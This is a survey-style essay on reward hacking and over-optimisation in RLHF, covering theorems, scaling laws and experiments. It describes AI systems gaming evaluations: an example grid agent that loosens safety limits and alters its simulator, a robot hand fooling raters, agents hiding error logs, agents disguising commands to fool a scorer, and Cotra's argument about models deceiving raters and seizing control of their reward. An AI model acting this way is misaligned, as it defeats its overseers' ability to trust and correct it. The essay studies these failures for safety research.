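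*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The proxy in the table is safe by that standard, because the policy that maximises it always gives A. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the proxy its method produces is not hackable in this weaker sense. Skalse's team rule out a guarantee that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, but optimising an imperfect proxy can still lead to a good policy.

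### A rare error can decide the policy

Developers tend to judge a reward model by its average accuracy, but a model with excellent average accuracy can still produce a terrible policy. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one rare kind, which the base policy writes once in a million responses. The model correctly gives ordinary responses 0.5, but it gives the rare ones 1 when they deserve 0. Its root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses is 0.001, and a test set of 10,000 comparisons has about a 2% chance of including one of the rare responses.

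A policy that maximises this score without restraint writes nothing else. The policy has moved so far that its coverage factor is 1,000, so the inequality from Tang and colleagues permits an average error of up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is the error that occurs.

In this case a KL penalty gives real protection, because switching entirely to freakish responses adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence and raises the learned reward by only half a point. With λ at 0.1, the ideal policy writes freakish responses 0.015% of the time, and with λ at 0.05, about 2% of the time. With λ at 0.03, it writes them 95% of the time, and average quality has fallen from 0.49 to 0.03. A developer who lowered λ gradually would notice almost nothing before quality collapsed.

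### Heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

The penalty works in that example because no score can exceed 1. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when errors can be enormous. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay.

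Suppose an error of size t has probability t⁻³ under the base policy, so an error of a million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could behave like the base policy 99.9% of the time and give the response with the million-point error the other 0.1%. This would raise the average proxy reward by 1,000. The new policy's divergence from the base policy would be roughly 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹⁸), or about 0.03 nats, a tiny fraction of the divergence that best-of-16 sampling produces.

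Under this heavy tail, larger errors gain the same reward for an even smaller penalty. Each row below shows a different way to gain 1,000 points, with the penalty under this tail and under an exponential tail, where an error of size t has probability e⁻ᵗ.

| Size of error | New probability | Cost with t⁻³ tail (nats) | Cost with e⁻ᵗ tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.4 | about 1,000 |
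| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.03 | about 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.00005 | about 1,000 |

Making a response more likely adds a KL divergence of roughly its new probability times the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become. The probability needed for a given gain in average reward is inversely proportional to the response's error. With the t⁻³ tail, the logarithm grows much more slowly than the error, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the error grows. With the exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as the error, so each point of reward requires about one nat, however large the error the policy exploits.

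Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the base policy, a policy can reach any target reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the base policy. If quality itself has a light tail, such a policy can be hardly any better than the base policy. Tightening the penalty cannot exclude these policies. Optimising by accepting only responses that score above a threshold has the same weakness under slightly stronger assumptions.

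They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although under the theorem quality only returns to its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish more sharply between a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

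Kwa's team prove that average quality grows without limit as λ approaches zero if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. The example with equal normal distributions is one such case.

They tested whether real reward models have heavy or light tails, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores were approximately normal for the smaller model on random strings and for the larger model on Llama's texts, which suggests light tails. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking chat models. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the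 time would have incurred about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

This evidence covers two models from 2023 and a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The team also inferred the tail of the error from the tail of the whole score. A model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so it cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but a large enough range of scores would have the same practical effect.

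Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent over-optimisation either, because real errors probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. At each quality level in that range, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Keeping responses that score above 1.5 gives an average quality of 0.70. Raising the cutoff to 3 reduces it to 0.34, because most responses that score this high are middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experimenters have measured over-optimisation in reward models that appear to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for RLHF's success so far.

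### How much information a safe objective needs

If training leaves a policy no better than it started, the money spent on training is wasted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would do much worse. They study consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

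They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two reference points. The higher one is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but doing little damage. The lower one is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, which would rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. In this model, danger comes from competence, because random behaviour is safe.

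They illustrate the idea with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

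The theorem puts a minimum on the information that a safe reward function must contain about what people want:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold moves away from the performance of an agent with an arbitrary reward. The division by a is needed because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the reward has to identify enough good ones that the agent can reach at least one.

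Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the level for an arbitrary reward is 0.01, so that D is 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be achieved with a probability above one in a billion, the reward function needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit. Even if labellers had ranked nine responses to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the resulting 1.2 million comparisons would supply at most 1.2 million bits, and the reward function would need nearly 2,000 times as many.

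A reward model also gets information from the language model it starts from, which was trained on a vast amount of text about what people like and dislike. That information counts towards the total, and 2.3 billion bits is under 300 megabytes, so the theorem would not rule out a safe reward at these values. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind for the coding agent, where an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Those figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for a real system.

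The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences don't work that way. A second theorem allows outcomes to form groups of equal value, which lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed would remain enormous, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are achievable in the same circumstances. If a broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" were almost always achievable in one way or another, *a* would be close to 1 and the minimum information needed would shrink to a few bits. Much of the disagreement with optimists such as Leike and Amodei is about this point, because they expect pretrained models to generalise across such broad groups.

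### Whether training reaches the worst case

Most of these theorems either describe the policy that scores highest on the proxy or prove that a bad policy exists. Training may reach neither. In the heavy-tailed example, the base policy writes the response with the million-point error once in 10¹⁸ attempts, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 300,000 episodes. A run of that length would almost certainly never sample the response from the base policy, but training could still reach it in stages if a series of increasingly overrated responses led towards it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow than that the policy will settle on the exploit that needs the least divergence.

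Developers can also remove a heavy tail by capping the reward. This works well when extreme scores are meaningless, but when they reflect real outcomes, the cap itself makes the reward inaccurate. Kwa's team give the example of a trading agent whose reward caps both profits and losses, which would give it no incentive to avoid losses beyond the cap, even ruinous ones.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be beneficial. If some of the equally promising default policies are in fact better than others, then however little information a designer can convey, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will beat the best uninformed behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a safe and useful level of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

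Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, try to say where that level lies. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible responses that would be suitable for a given prompt. Extra divergence raises this ceiling only until K reaches the logarithm. With p at 0.001, 50,000 comparisons support about 4.6 nats and a million support about 7.6. Twenty times the data therefore raises the highest possible gain by only 28%. Their advice is to let the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes some of what the comparisons could teach. In this model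 a comparison says nothing about responses outside it, so a reward model that generalises well could support more.

A level of optimisation that was safe for one system may be unsafe for the next. Skalse and colleagues point out that better optimisation often brings abrupt changes in behaviour. In one widely studied simulation, a running robot learned to cartwheel, and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Nothing in earlier runs had suggested that the reward permitted this. For the same reason, years of successful RLHF with weaker policies are limited evidence that it will work with stronger ones.

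These results mostly hold the reward fixed while the policy improves, so they apply less directly to Leike's plan to replace each reward model before it fails. Marklund and colleagues agree that an agent should do better if it keeps learning what its designers want, by asking them about uncertain outcomes or receiving corrections as it acts. They do not settle when such updating would be enough to avert catastrophe.

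## The case that the failures grow with capability

Leike's plan to replace each reward model before it fails depends on people noticing when it begins to fail. But some researchers expect RLHF to become less trustworthy as models improve, because models' skill at winning approval will grow faster than evaluators' skill at judging.

The argument that the failures grow with capability starts from the gap between what raters approve of and what is good. When raters misjudge quality, training favours the answer that looks better. A more capable model has more ways to exploit this gap. It can write more persuasive arguments, predict what a particular reader hopes to hear, or change the log that a rater will read. Raters improve more slowly, since next year's will have about as much time and knowledge as this year's. They penalise the errors they notice, so training removes those errors and leaves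 the rest.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work, and raters can spot half of them. If training removes 90% of the errors they can spot and none of the others, 55 remain, and raters can spot only five of those. The model now makes fewer errors, but anyone who checks its work as the raters did will miss ten out of every eleven.

So the argument predicts that a growing share of errors will be hidden, though the total number of errors could still fall. To conclude that RLHF's failures will do more harm, the argument's defenders need at least one of two further claims, and they make both. The first is that training creates new hidden errors by rewarding concealment, and the second is that people will trust models with work in which a single hidden error does great harm.

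In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize about why models exploit rewards differently as they improve. Any score compresses many qualities into one number, so very different responses can earn the same reward. A valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce. They expect weaker policies to exploit surface features such as length and politeness, and more capable ones to fabricate reasoning, exploit a judge's biases and finally tamper with tests or logs.

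### Which problems better feedback could fix

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) classify the method's problems as tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if better practice could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Careless mistakes are tractable. Partial observability, where raters see only some of what happened, is also tractable because developers can often show them more.

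Two of the fundamental problems support the argument that models outpace their evaluators. People judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time. A policy can also earn their approval by misleading them.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between fundamental and solvable problems is not sharp. It depends partly on what counts as RLHF. In Leike's plan, AI assistants help the raters. A problem that is fundamental for unaided people might be solvable with such help, and whether to call the result RLHF is a question of definition.

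The survey also gives reasons to doubt that raters will improve on their own. Companies often pay raters per example, which rewards haste, and some people hired for this kind of work now use chatbots to do it. Developers also cannot easily measure the damage, because they usually test a reward model by training a policy against it and asking people to rate the results, so the test has the same blind spots as the training data.

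Comparisons can mislead even when raters are honest and careful. In one of the survey's examples, a rater always values type A answers at 1. The rater values type B answers at 10 when their merit is apparent, which is 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. Type B answers are worth 4 on average by the rater's own estimates, but the rater chooses type A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those choices will score type A about 0.4 points higher. If capable models produce more work whose merit is hard to see, this mistake should become more common.

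### The robot hand

An early experiment showed that even an unsophisticated policy can fool its raters. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched flat images from one viewpoint and could not judge depth. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and the raters rewarded this as a real grasp.

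The policy found a position that earned approval by trial and error, without any model of the raters, and training reinforced it. Casper's team classify the case as tractable because a second camera would have exposed the trick. They add that a rater with too little time or attention is limited in much the same way as one with a single camera, even when all the information is available.

The experiment is weak evidence for a trend, because it shows that a simple policy can do this but does not test whether better policies do it more. The link to capability comes from the work people now give models. Raters do not see most of what an agent does when it edits files, runs commands and reads web pages.

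### What raters reward when they see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when the policy can see everything but the rater sees only an observation, such as a log. In their model, the rater uses the observation to form a belief about what probably happened, then rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rating as if the rater had seen everything.

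Every run of a task therefore has a true value and an apparent value, which is the value the rater expects after seeing the observation. Lang's team define two errors:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

For any policy, averaging over its runs gives

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

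RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. Suppose no policy has both the highest apparent value and the highest true value. Moving from the truly best policy to the one RLHF selects then raises apparent value and lowers true value, which widens the gap between them. Since this gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both.

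If overestimation rises, the policy exhibits deceptive inflation, because it earns its higher rating partly by making its work look better than it is. If underestimation falls, it exhibits overjustification, because it gives up some true value to make its good work more visible. The theorem guarantees at least one of the two, assuming unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation. It also applies to DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

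Both failures appear in examples about installing software. In the first, an agent must install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its chips, and can add an instruction that discards error messages. When CUDA does not appear in the log, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, the agent learns through RLHF to hide its errors.

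In the second example, the agent has to install the Python library NumPy, and a successful installation prints nothing. A rater who takes the lack of output to mean that the agent skipped the step will give the agent a lower rating. The agent then learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

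A policy is "deceptive" here if it raises its rating by systematically causing false beliefs, whether or not it intends to. The theorem compares ideal end points, so it does not show how much value is lost or whether a real training run gets that far. A stronger optimiser may get closer to the policy with the highest apparent value, but that is an extra assumption, because the theorem does not include capability.

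### A worked case

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, fails with an error message 30% of the time and fails silently 10% of the time. A rater who sees an error message knows that the task failed. If there is no message, the rater infers an 86% chance of success, because 60 of every 70 such runs succeed. Averaged over all runs, the rater's estimate is 0.7 × 86%, or 60%, which equals the true success rate.

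If training teaches the agent to hide every error message, all its logs are clean, and the rater still infers an 86% chance of success from each one. The agent's rated success rises from 60% to 86%, while its real success stays at 60%.

The increase occurs only if the rater doesn't know that the agent hides its errors. A rater who knew would learn nothing from a clean log and would infer 60%. Lang's team show that, in general, if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its environment, the average apparent value equals the average true value. They describe that condition as unrealistic.

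General suspicion is not enough. If the rater believes the agent hides a share h of its error messages, the rater should expect a success rate of 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.3h) among runs with clean logs.

| Share of errors the rater thinks are hidden | Rated success if the agent shows its errors | Rated success if it hides them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 86% |
| Half | 49% | 71% |
| All | 42% | 60% |

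The concealing agent gets the higher rating in every row. A rater who assumes the worst judges that agent correctly but lowers the open agent's rating to 42%. The incentive to conceal disappears only if raters know what this particular agent does or treat suspected concealment as worse than failure.

In the simulations that Lang's team ran on the CUDA example, a heavier penalty for hiding errors and a more suspicious rater both pushed the agent towards open logging. But in one case, where the rater treated silence as 90% likely to mean concealment, the agent attempted an installation that it would have done better to skip, because skipping it would have looked like hiding a failure.

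### Correcting for what raters cannot see

If a developer knew what raters believed when they saw each log, training could take those beliefs into account. Lang's team tried this in four versions of their examples, in all of which standard RLHF had failed. It produced the best policy in three, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck.

The remaining failure occurs because comparisons reveal only the average value of the behaviors that could have produced what the rater saw, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the rater considers both equally likely, values of 5 for each produce the same ratings as 10 for switching the messages off and 0 for leaving them on. A reward model that learned the second pair of values would reward the agent for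 concealing errors, and more comparisons could not rule that pair out.

In other cases, such as the NumPy example, the structure of the task removes this ambiguity, and small mistakes about what raters believe cause only small mistakes in the learned values. But finding out what raters believe is hard in practice, because people do not hold a probability for every possible state of a computer system, and different raters believe different things.

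### From rewarded mistakes to a strategy

The robot hand found its raters' blind spot by chance. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that a capable enough model would look for blind spots deliberately. She imagines a company using human feedback to train one model on many difficult tasks until it can do frontier science. By then, the model knows that it is a model in training and understands how people judge it.

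Because raters make systematic mistakes, a model that is always honest earns slightly less reward than one that deceives them whenever doing so would earn more. Cotra calls the latter policy "playing the training game". It does limited damage while people can still supervise the model, because the model behaves well almost all the time. Once many copies are working faster than people can follow, the surest way for the model to keep its reward high may be to seize control of the reward. If people caught a failed attempt and penalised it, the model might learn to wait for a better opportunity instead of learning to be honest.

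Her conclusion that a takeover would be more likely than not assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted the first and third assumptions to simplify the discussion, not as forecasts.

Events in 2026 have tested the first assumption. In a later post, Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying its unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment".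 The slowdowns show that companies respond to failures they detect, but Cotra's argument is mainly about undetected ones.

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. Patel (2026), in the interview *Ajeya Cotra*, introduces her as one of three people who investigated OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The agents had found a universal way to cheat at their tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work, so they looked for ways to fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found commands that an agent had disguised as other commands. This is close to the CUDA example, except that the agents were reasoning about their evaluator. The evaluator was a program, though, so the incident is only indirect evidence about human feedback.

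### Giving evaluators more to work with

One reply is that developers can improve what evaluators see by providing full logs, extra cameras or a second model that looks for flaws. Lang's team suggests combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

In the worked case, a success is worth 1, a visible failure is worth 0, and raters sometimes open the complete record. If they score a concealed error as an ordinary failure, the model still gains by hiding errors unless they inspect every run. If they score it at −5, the model no longer gains once they inspect about 15% of runs. This supports Leike's view that supervisors need only some chance of checking each action, provided that they penalise concealment heavily.

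Inspection works only if the inspector can recognise the error in the complete record. It would have solved the problem of the robot hand, and it would solve the CUDA example. It helps much less with a subtle flaw in a long proof or a biased research plan, where the inspector has all the information and still cannot see the error. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra compared humanity's position to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a fortune and must choose someone to manage it. Giving the child more paperwork would not help them choose an honest manager.

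### Whether better understanding helps

Optimists also reply that a more capable model understands the intended task better. Cotra agrees, but thinks this doesn't answer the concern. A model that understands people well can predict both what they want and what they will approve, and where the two differ, training rewards what they will approve.

Her answer is less convincing if the two rarely differ. In the worked case, hiding errors raised the agent's rating by 26 percentage points because it failed so often. Suppose a better agent succeeds 95% of the time, fails visibly 4% of the time and fails silently 1% of the time. Hiding its errors raises its rating by only four points, from 95% to 99%, so training rewards concealment much less. Competence reduces the incentive as long as the tasks stay the same, but people tend to give better models harder tasks, which raises the failure rate again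 and makes the failures harder to notice.

Redwood Research's account of models giving misleading reports on very hard tasks is consistent with failures growing with capability. But its author often uses models for such tasks, so this experience does not show whether the problem is getting worse.

### Evidence that could refute the argument

Cotra predicts good behaviour in everyday use, so observing it does little to refute her version. She thinks human feedback and obvious safety measures are probably enough to fix the faults that would make a model unpopular, such as prejudiced remarks or deleting a user's code. She and the optimists therefore both expect failure rates to fall in ordinary tests.

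A better test would compare two groups of evaluators across several generations of models. One group would work under normal conditions, and the other would have complete records, ample time and known correct answers. If the argument is right, the first group should miss a growing share of the errors the second group finds. If that share stayed steady or shrank on tasks as hard as the ones people assign in practice, ordinary evaluators would be keeping up. Experiments with human judges have begun to measure parts of this.

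Testing the claim about concealment requires a different comparison, between real success and rated success. If training on approval raised real success as much as rated success, even in models that could easily hide their failures, then it would not be teaching them to hide. It would also help to measure how often stronger and weaker models exploit their graders, but a low rate is persuasive only if the researchers could have detected the exploits.

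Cotra's prediction about strategy is the hardest to refute. Researchers could give models chances to cheat when detection seems impossible, and see whether more capable models cheat less often. But a model that understood its situation well might suspect a test and not cheat. Investigations of real incidents avoid that problem, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed.

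## How over-optimisation depends on the reward model and the preference data

Optimists expect a better reward model to let developers optimise harder before quality falls. To test this, researchers have to optimise policies well past the point where a sensible developer would stop, then judge the results by some standard other than the reward model used in training. Human judges are expensive, so most experiments use a larger reward model instead.

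### An early test with human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human labellers to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters.

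Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model still predicted high quality, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' choices.

The team also selected summaries by ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. This was early evidence that a better measure can be optimised further before quality falls.

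Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human, but it was still biased against shorter summaries, which a policy could exploit. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time.

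### Two laws for the rise and fall of quality

Tracing such curves for many reward models would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

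With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average reward is zero, the curves are close to

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how quickly optimisation improves responses at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and its preference data. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to that point.

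Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to data they already had.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β

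and the gold reward there is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β times d. The formulas also give the point at which optimisation has undone all its own gains. For best-of-n this happens at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and for reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

A change in β affects the two peaks very differently. The values below are illustrative, with α set to 1 and β reduced by a quarter for each method.

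| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |

For reinforcement learning, reducing β by a quarter moves the peak to a divergence five times as large. Improving the reward model is therefore very valuable, but a small error in estimating β also causes a large error in predicting when to stop.

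KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one, so reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement. When Gao's team plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

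### Which changes moved the peak

Larger reward models did better, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same as reward models grew, while β fell. A larger reward model therefore did little to speed up the early gains, but it delayed the decline. The team attribute β mainly to responses unlike those in the training data (the extremal form of Goodhart's law), so they interpret its fall as growing robustness. This is the clearest experimental support for the optimists' claim about reward models.

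More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training longer on the same comparisons did not fix this. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

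Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' comparison. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, whereas it should have been wider for the larger policy if larger policies were better at exploiting a reward model. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and newer tests use far more capable policies. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward.

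A stronger KL penalty let the policy earn more proxy reward at a given divergence, but no more gold reward. It made the policy stop diverging from its starting point sooner, as ending the run early would have done. The team suspected that this result depended on their training settings, and later experiments with several reward models found that a small penalty helped.

### What fresh comparisons add

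Gao's formula also gives a prediction for the optimists' favourite remedy, fresh comparisons. Suppose developers divide a run of total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so the total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Using k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd ln k. With α at 1, β at 0.3 and d at 10, the gold reward is 3.1 after one round and 7.3 after four. This gain depends on β but not on α, so fresh comparisons don't reduce losses already included in α, such as those from random noise in the scores.

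The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must also fail for large k, because the law does not hold over very short distances. The assumption of a constant β was already open to doubt, because Anthropic's reward models had predicted raters' choices less accurately for later policies' responses than for early ones. This suggests that each round starts with a somewhat worse reward model.

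In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but for most variants the improvement slowed after the third. A little over-optimisation remained in every variant after the fourth.

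Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked far better than training it on only the newest ones or on a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. But restarting also resets the policy's distance from the base policy to zero, which violates the formula's assumption that distances add up across rounds. Anthropic's routine of pooling all its data and retraining from scratch matches the version that Wolf and colleagues found most robust.

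### How slowly more comparisons help

Gao's team found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026 with their ceiling on the gain in true reward. For M comparisons and K nats, it grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The proof gives two limits on how much a policy can raise the average reward, and the smaller one applies. For the limit that depends on K, the base policy chooses responses without regard to their reward, so the reward of its choice follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory then shows that a policy K nats away from the base policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Minimising this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

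In this model, M limits how well a policy can do because comparisons give information only about the responses they include. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and only a share p of these suit any particular prompt. At best, then, a policy can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws. The highest of m such draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 ln m), which grows slowly with m, so adding data helps slowly.

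A developer can get fairly close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. This gives their complete ranking, so the policy can choose the best one that suits the prompt. When the divergence budget and the number of useful comparisons are both large, this method achieves at least about 70% of the maximum.

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs of responses for each. On 128 new prompts they drew 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, four candidate laws explained the following shares of the variation in that peak:

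| Peak gold reward grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, √(ln M) and ln M fitted almost equally well, and ln M fitted very slightly better when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

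In either case the returns diminish quickly. A hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 10,000 to a million, raises √(ln M) only from 3.03 to 3.72, so a gain proportional to √(ln M) would grow by 22%. Stiennon's result is similar, with each doubling of the data adding the same small amount of accuracy.

This law describes the effect of adding more data of the same kind. All the responses came from one fixed policy, and the experiment selected or reweighted them without training a new policy. Comparisons of a newer policy's responses can help more than the same number of comparisons of the older policy's responses, as Anthropic showed by mixing responses from early and late models.

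### Direct preference methods

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon's summarising task, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

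All three methods produced a hump-shaped curve. With loose constraints, the largest models often performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence and about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

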